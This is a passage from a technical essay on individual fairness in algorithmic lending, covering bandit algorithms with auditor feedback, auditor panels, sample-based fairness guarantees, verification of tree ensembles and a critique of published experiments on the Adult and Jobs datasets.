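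After this change, the problem is a standard one called a combinatorial semi-bandit, in which a program makes several yes-or-no choices at once and sees the results of only the yes choices. Bechavod and Roth apply two existing algorithms. With Exp2, regret and the number of rounds with violations both grow like T^(4/5). But Exp2 keeps a separate weight for every possible classifier. If the classifiers are rules like "has a degree and no previous default" and the file has 20 yes-or-no features, Exp2 needs about 3.5 billion weights. The faster algorithm avoids storing these weights, but both quantities then grow like T^(41/45), which is close to T. Bechavod's changing penalty improves these rates to T^(2/3) for regret and T^(5/6) for violations.

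| Work | What auditors report | Outcomes the lender sees | Growth of regret | Growth of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillen and colleagues | Every violated pair | Chosen applicants | √T | log T |
| Bechavod and colleagues | One violated pair | Everyone | √T | √T, with the extra assumption |
| Bechavod | A panel's objection | Everyone | √T | T^(3/4) |
| Bechavod and Roth, Exp2 | A panel's objection | Approved applicants | T^(4/5) | T^(4/5) |
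| Bechavod | A panel's objection | Approved applicants | T^(2/3) | T^(5/6) |

Gillen and colleagues assume linear rewards, so their algorithm can learn from the rewards of only the people it chooses. They also count violated pairs, while the others count rounds with at least one violation.

These rates don't predict how many violations a lender will see. Over a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, or 3% of rounds. But Bechavod's theorem multiplies it by several factors, including k^(7/4), which is 56 for ten applicants per round. That factor alone raises the limit to 1.8 million violations in a million rounds, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee until after more than ten million rounds. The actual number of violations could be much smaller.

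### Showing auditors the chances

Auditors have to judge people's chances of approval, not the decisions that result from a random draw. Suppose the lender tosses a coin to choose between a classifier that approves only Iris and one that approves only Jonas. Both have the same chance of approval, one half, but an auditor who saw only the chosen classifier would object every time.

This causes a practical problem for the faster algorithms, which never calculate anyone's chances and can only draw one classifier at a time from a mixture they don't compute explicitly. The lender therefore has to draw many classifiers and show the auditors how often each applicant would be approved. Bechavod and Roth's theorem uses T draws in every round, which is a million for a lender that plans a million rounds. In the version of Bechavod's method where the lender sees every outcome, the number of draws depends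 mainly on how small a violation the auditors should notice. For violations of 0.1, three applicants per round and a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives about 119,000 draws. This still takes a lot of computation, because each draw requires training a classifier on all the data so far.

### Panels that disagree

Bechavod and Roth also replace the single auditor with a panel, because the people affected may not trust any one person to judge fairness. The lender sets a threshold γ, and a pair counts as a violation when at least a fraction γ of the panel objects. At γ = 1 every member must object, while at a low enough γ one objection is enough.

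For any one pair, the panel objects exactly when one particular auditor does. Suppose five auditors would let Iris's and Jonas's chances differ by up to 0.1, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.5, and γ is 60%. Three auditors have to object, which happens exactly when the gap exceeds 0.25. The auditor with the third-strictest limit for this pair therefore determines the panel's verdict, whatever policy the lender uses. A different auditor may be decisive for Jonas and Kira, because an auditor can be strict about one pair and lenient about another.

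The panel's combined judgements can be odd even if each member's are sensible. Suppose one auditor thinks Iris and Jonas are alike and Kira is different, another thinks Jonas and Kira are alike and Iris is different, and a third thinks all three are alike. By majority vote, Iris is like Jonas and Jonas is like Kira, but Iris is not like Kira. If people who are alike must have equal chances, the lender has to give all three the same chance, and the majority's view that Iris and Kira differ has no effect. The algorithms still work in this case because they don't need the triangle inequality.

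Bechavod extends the result to every voting rule under which an additional objection can never cancel a violation. For example, a panel of five could find a violation if its chair objects or if any four members do. If the chair is the auditor who tolerates a gap of 0.1 between Iris and Jonas, the panel's decision on that pair always matches the chair's. If the chair is the one who tolerates 0.5, the decision always matches that of the auditor who tolerates 0.35.

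The voting rule affects how much work the auditors have to do. If every auditor has a veto, each can stop after naming one unfair pair. Under majority rule, they have to go through all the pairs. If they stopped after one, three auditors who all object to the same pair might each report a different one, and the panel would miss the violation they agree on.

### Rewarding fairness instead of enforcing it

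In *Metric-Free Individual Fairness with Cooperative Contextual Bandits*, Hu and Rangwala (2020) make fairness part of the reward that the bandit learns to maximise. The bandit needs only a number for how fair its decisions were, so it can learn from almost any measure of fairness, including ones that standard training methods can't handle.

But rewarding fairness doesn't limit the number of violations. Suppose the program gets an extra $50 for each fair round, but an unfair policy earns $60 more per round from loans. The program then maximises its total by being unfair in every round, and further learning will only reinforce this. Bechavod and colleagues' imaginary copies also act as a penalty on unfairness, but the researchers choose C so that the penalty exceeds anything the program could gain in accuracy in the same round. To do the same, a designer who rewards fairness has to know the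 most that unfairness could earn.

### Unreliable complaints

The guarantee still holds if the auditor names one violating pair and misses others. But if the auditor misses every violation in a round, the program gets no signal, so few reported violations may only mean that the auditor was careless.

The methods of Bechavod and colleagues and their successors still work when auditors keep changing their standards, but the best fair policy has to satisfy every standard in the round where it applied. Suppose one panel in ten objects to almost any difference in how applicants are treated. The best fair policy must then treat everyone in those rounds nearly alike. Because it is a single fixed rule, it probably has to treat similar people in the other rounds nearly alike too. Its predictions may be poor, and a lender that does as well as this policy may still have learned very little.

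Some recent work studies related problems outside bandits. *FairExpand* (2025) addresses individual fairness in networks when information about who is similar covers only part of the data. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) asks a language model to classify cases while obeying a similarity condition, so the model makes the decisions. A language model could instead audit a lender's decisions, and could easily compare all 45 pairs in a round of ten applicants. But finding few violations would show only that the chances the lender gave applicants fit the model's answers, and someone would still have to check those answers against people's judgements.

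A lender can also ask people about similarity directly, without waiting for them to object to its decisions. Shah analyses a cautious approach that adjusts the scores of a fixed group of people to satisfy every standard the answers have not yet ruled out. If the true standard has a 95% chance of being among these, the scores have at least a 95% chance of satisfying it. Further answers can rule out more standards, which never increases the adjustment needed.

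Rough answers may be enough for this. In one family of cases that Shah constructs, asking who is similar leads to an adjustment at most twice as large as the smallest possible one, and the number of answers needed doesn't grow with the size of the group. Getting within 10% of the smallest adjustment also requires judgements about how large a gap is acceptable, and the number of those judgements grows with the square of the number of people.

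## Checking a policy and reading the published tests

An auditor who has the lender's policy, the distance and L can check the fairness condition without knowing how the lender learned the policy:

1. Fix one version of the policy, because two versions may give the same file different chances without violating the condition.
2. Get each applicant's chance of approval, not the decision that followed from it.
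3. For each pair, divide the difference in chances by the distance. A result above L is a violation. Two people at distance zero must have equal chances, so check those pairs separately.
4. Search hardest near the decision boundary, where chances usually change fastest.
5. Report how many pairs violate the condition and by how much.

For the last step, *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* uses the largest ratio from step 3. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* uses the share of sampled pairs that violate the limit and the average excess over the permitted difference. An auditor needs both kinds of measure. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a lender with its boundary at 0.6 promises L = 5. The table shows three policies that break this promise.

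| Policy | Largest ratio | Random pairs in violation | Average excess in those pairs | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance rises from 0 to 1 between 0.51 and 0.69 | 5.6 | 4% | 3 points | 10 points |
| Chance rises from 0 to 1 between 0.55 and 0.65 | 10 | 4% | 17 points | 50 points |
| Cut-off at 0.6 | Unlimited | 4% | 33 points | Almost 100 points |

A policy that is slightly too steep and a plain cut-off have the same share of violations, so the share does not measure how serious the violations are. Random pairs are also an inefficient way to find violations, since 96% of them comply. If the auditor takes only pairs with both scores between 0.55 and 0.65, half violate the condition under the cut-off, and all do under the other two policies.

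With several features, the auditor can use repeated halving to find where the chance of approval changes steeply. The auditor starts with one applicant who is certain of approval and one who is certain of refusal, gets the chance for an invented applicant halfway between them, and keeps the half over which the chance changes more. Each step halves the distance and reduces the difference in chances by at most half, so the ratio of difference to distance never falls. Under the cut-off rule, applicants with scores of 0.2 and 0.9 have a ratio of 1.4, which is within the limit, but after two invented applicants the ratio is 5.7. Yes-or-no features have no midpoint, so the auditor has to switch those separately.

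If the lender builds its policy as Xue and colleagues do, the auditor can prove that the policy complies for every possible file. The proof holds only if the chances in the linear program satisfy the condition for every pair and the lender calculates everyone else's chance exactly from the boundary. This calculation is slow, and a lender that approximates it to save time could lose the guarantee.

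### When only decisions are visible

Outsiders can often see who was approved or refused, but not each person's chance of approval. To estimate the difference between two people's chances to within m, with 95% confidence, they need about 1.92/m² decisions for each person if both chances are near one half. That is about 190 decisions each for a margin of 10 percentage points, 770 for 5 points and 19,000 for 1 point. With L = 5, Ana's and Ben's chances may differ by up to one point, so even a check with a one-point margin would take about 38,000 decisions in total.

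A cut-off is much easier to detect. If Ana's and Ben's chances were 0.505 and 0.495, five approvals in a row for her and five refusals in a row for him would happen only about once in a thousand attempts. This test works only if the lender makes a new draw each time.

In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that compares each new decision with all earlier ones and raises an alarm when similar inputs have led to dissimilar outputs. They ran it on a sequence of 10.5 million records. In tests on standard benchmarks, training for fairness or robustness reduced the number of alarms, but most models still triggered some.

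A lender that uses lotteries would have to give this monitor each applicant's chance of approval instead of the final decision, as it would with human auditors. The lender would also have to restart the monitor with each new policy, unless it wants to apply the stricter condition that compares Carla in January with Dan in June. A run without alarms shows only that the people who actually applied got consistent treatment. As Gupta and colleagues point out, the model may still be unfair to pairs of people who haven't appeared yet.

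### What a sample can certify

If an auditor draws 2,000 applicants at random, divides them into 1,000 separate pairs and finds no violations, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of all pairs violate the condition. Checking all 1,999,000 possible pairs among those applicants would not provide 1,999,000 independent pieces of evidence, because the pairs share people.

No such sample can show that the exact condition holds for everyone, because it may miss a small group that the lender treats badly. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, therefore relax the condition. A policy is approximately fair if, for two people drawn at random,

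|p(x) − p(x')| > d(x, x') + γ

with probability at most α. The distance here already includes the scaling by L. The number γ allows slightly too large a difference, and α allows a small share of pairs to exceed even that.

The 0.3% figure assumes the lender fixed its policy before the auditor drew the sample. A policy trained on the same people might be fair to them but unfair to others. Rothblum and Yona prove that approximate fairness carries over to new people even then, if the sample is large enough and the family of possible policies isn't too complex. The sample they need grows with the inverse square of the extra slack in both α and γ, so halving both slacks takes sixteen times as many people.

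Rothblum and Yona also show that the exact condition can make learning infeasible. They construct two distances that no efficient program can tell apart. Under the first, everyone is at distance 1 from everyone else, so the condition restricts nothing. Under the second, each person has a hidden counterpart at distance zero with the opposite outcome, so every fair rule must be wrong half the time. An efficient program that must be fair under either distance can do little better than guess, even when the first one applies. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption, and Rothblum and Yona accept that the distances are arguably contrived. A lender with an ordinary geometric distance can avoid the problem by using a formula that limits how fast chances change everywhere.

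The relaxed condition mainly protects large groups. If α is 1%, at most 10% of people can suffer violations relative to more than 10% of the population. But a lender could still treat 0.5% of the population, or 500 out of 100,000 applicants, unfairly relative to everyone else.

The choice of α also depends on L. When scores are spread evenly, a plain cut-off well inside the range violates the condition for 1/L² of random pairs, which is 4% at L = 5 and 1% at L = 10. With α at 5%, the lender could keep the cut-off that the condition is meant to rule out. The auditor should set α far below 1/L² or test only close pairs near the boundary.

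*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) relaxes the condition to averages over many chosen sets of pairs, such as all pairs with one member from each of two groups. In each set, the average difference in predictions may exceed the average distance by at most a small tolerance. Their program needs only noisy judgments of the distance for a random sample of pairs.

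Sets of pairs drawn only from broad groups are not enough. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one racial group has better credit than another on average, even after the scores are adjusted for bias. A lender could then meet the average requirement for the two groups while treating unqualified members of the first better than qualified members of the second. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend a large collection of overlapping sets, such as those defined by short combinations of features.

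The number of judgments grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets. Suppose each set contains at least 5% of the sampled pairs and the tolerance is 0.1. Ignoring constants, a thousand sets need about 20,000 judgments and a million sets need about 34,000. Either number is a lot of work for a panel of experts. A policy can also meet the limit on average while seriously violating it for one pair. If ten pairs each have a permitted difference of 0.1, the lender can treat nine pairs equally and give the members of the tenth opposite decisions, because the average difference is still 0.1.

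### Searching all possible files

Some recent tools examine every possible file instead of a sample, but they can't do this one file at a time. The datasets in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ possible files, and checking the largest number at a million files a second would take about 130 years. Many testers therefore search for examples of unfairness, but *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) notes that finding none does not automatically prove fairness.

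Tree ensembles, which add up or average the outputs of many decision trees, are easier to check completely. Their splits divide the possible files into boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same output. In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) use a logic solver to find pairs of boxes where changing a protected attribute reverses the decision. They then calculate what share of all possible files these reversals affect. In 25 tests across five datasets, with 50 trees per model, their method found the exact share every time, taking about 131 seconds on average.

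In Zhao and colleagues' model of the Adult census data, which predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, changing a person's age could reverse the prediction for 0.36% of possible files, but changing race or sex never did. For German Credit, a dataset of good and bad credit risks, the shares were 2.2% for sex and 0.04% for age. The best of four search-based testers found 1,930 of the files affected by age in an hour, while Zhao and colleagues' method produced 999,987 in 32 seconds.

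These percentages count every possible file equally, including combinations that hardly any real applicant has. A result of zero for race also doesn't rule out redlining by postcode.

Zhao and colleagues' test can also allow small differences in the other features, which brings it closer to the Lipschitz condition. But any yes-or-no rule that depends on a continuous feature then fails the test at its cut-off, so they let the auditor ignore predictions below a chosen level of confidence. Ana and Ben are right next to the cut-off, so a lender that always approves her and always declines him could pass the test with this setting.

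In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the boxes in which changing protected features can move the model's output by more than a set amount. The count is approximate, but the user chooses the permitted error and confidence level. On 3,194 test problems from ten datasets, their tool was about ten times faster than the alternatives.

This is closer to the Lipschitz condition because it measures how much the output changes. But if the output were a chance of approval, a tree model could not satisfy the exact condition for a continuous feature that affects the output, because the output jumps at each split. A lender would have to smooth the output or allow some slack, like Rothblum and Yona's γ.

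Neural networks don't divide the possible files into such convenient boxes. *FairQuant* (2024) presents a method that certifies part of the input space as fair, identifies another part as unfair and reports the percentage in each. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) builds the guarantee into the network's training, as Xue and colleagues do for bandits.

### The tests on Adult and Jobs

Xue and colleagues tested their greedy algorithm on two real datasets, Adult and Jobs. Adult had 43,303 records after they removed incomplete ones and kept only eight countries of origin, and the task was again to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Jobs had 73,462 records, and the task was to predict whether someone is employed. The two arms were the two possible predictions, and a correct prediction earned a reward of 1.

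Each experiment was repeated 50 times, with up to 32,768 decisions. Raising L from 0.25 to 4 increased accuracy on both datasets, as the theory predicts. But the reported accuracy includes the first 1,244 decisions, which the algorithm made by tossing a coin. The coin is right half the time, so we can estimate the accuracy of the remaining decisions.

| Dataset | L | Reported accuracy | Estimated accuracy after the coin phase |
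|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.25 | 74.31% | 75.3% |
| Adult | 4 | 76.76% | 77.8% |
| Jobs | 0.25 | 54.01% | 54.2% |
| Jobs | 4 | 57.47% | 57.8% |

About 75% of the people in Adult's complete records earn $50,000 or less, so always predicting the lower income would be right about 75% of the time. Xue and colleagues don't report the share in their slightly smaller selection, but it is probably similar. The learned policies are therefore hardly better than this constant prediction at L = 0.25, and about three points better at L = 4. Xue and colleagues don't report the shares for Jobs either. Always predicting the more common employment status would be right at least half the time, so the policies' advantage at L = 4 is at most about eight points. If 54% of the people had the same employment status, the policies at L = 0.25 would have almost no advantage.

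The fairness condition may not be the main reason for the low accuracy. Xue and colleagues turned each person's file into 46 numbers for Adult and 21 for Jobs, then reduced these to three by principal component analysis. This method keeps the combinations of features that vary most between people, whether or not they help to predict income or employment. For the real data, they didn't report how an unconstrained learner performed on the same three numbers, so we can't tell how much the fairness condition reduced accuracy and how much the compression did.

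The compression also determines who counts as similar. Distance is measured as the ℓ1 distance between the three numbers, so two people who differ only in the discarded combinations are at distance zero and must have the same chance. But the inputs included race and sex for Adult, and gender, age group and a mental health indicator for Jobs, so the method can treat people as less alike because of these characteristics.

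Xue and colleagues also standardised every feature before the compression, which gives extra weight to membership of small groups. Changing a yes-or-no feature that applies to 1% of people moves a file by about ten standard deviations, compared with two for a feature that applies to half. The effect on the final distance depends on each feature's weight in the three components, and without those weights nobody can tell what L = 4 permits for two particular people.

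The feedback was also more informative than a lender's. If the program predicts a low income and earns nothing, the person must have a high income, so either prediction reveals the person's income level. The algorithm estimates the reward of each prediction separately, but it still benefits because wrongly predicting low incomes for a group lowers its rewards for that prediction, which improves its estimates. A lender that wrongly declines a group gets no such feedback, so these tests can't show whether the lotteries near the boundary provide enough information for lending.

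Predicting someone's income also doesn't give them anything. Both kinds of mistake count equally in these tests, whereas a lender usually loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan. Xue and colleagues report only accuracy for the real data, so the results don't show which people faced lotteries or how their chances differed by race or sex.

### What a convincing lending test would need

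Some recent experiments hide the outcomes of declined loans. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses credit-score data to simulate borrowers whose scores change after the model's predictions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that simple ways of handling the missing outcomes don't guarantee fairness. The paper's algorithm did about as well in partly simulated environments as one given every outcome. Both papers are about long-term fairness, though, rather than whether similar applicants get similar chances.

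A test of Lipschitz fairness can't simply replay an ordinary lender's records, because nobody knows whether the applicants it declined would have repaid. Records from a lottery are more useful if the lender recorded each applicant's chance of getting a loan. A loan to someone who had a 25% chance can count as four loans to similar applicants, which lets researchers estimate what another policy would have earned. But with L = 5 and scores spread evenly, our lender uses lotteries only for scores between 0.5 and 0.7, so its records would provide no direct evidence about lending to people with scores below 0.5.

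The best test would be a live trial that randomly assigns applicants to a fair learner or to the same learner without the fairness condition. The lender would publish L and the distance beforehand, give race and sex no weight in the distance, and let an auditor check both policies. After the loans matured, it would report profit, defaults and approval rates by group, along with the share of violations and their size.

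Such a trial would have to be large. With the earlier gain of $400 on a repaid loan and loss of $600 on a default, the standard deviation of profit is about $270 per applicant, while fairness at L = 5 costs only $1.67 per applicant. Even a margin of error equal to that cost would require about 200,000 applicants in each group. At L = 2, the cost is $10.42, and about 5,000 applicants in each group would be enough.
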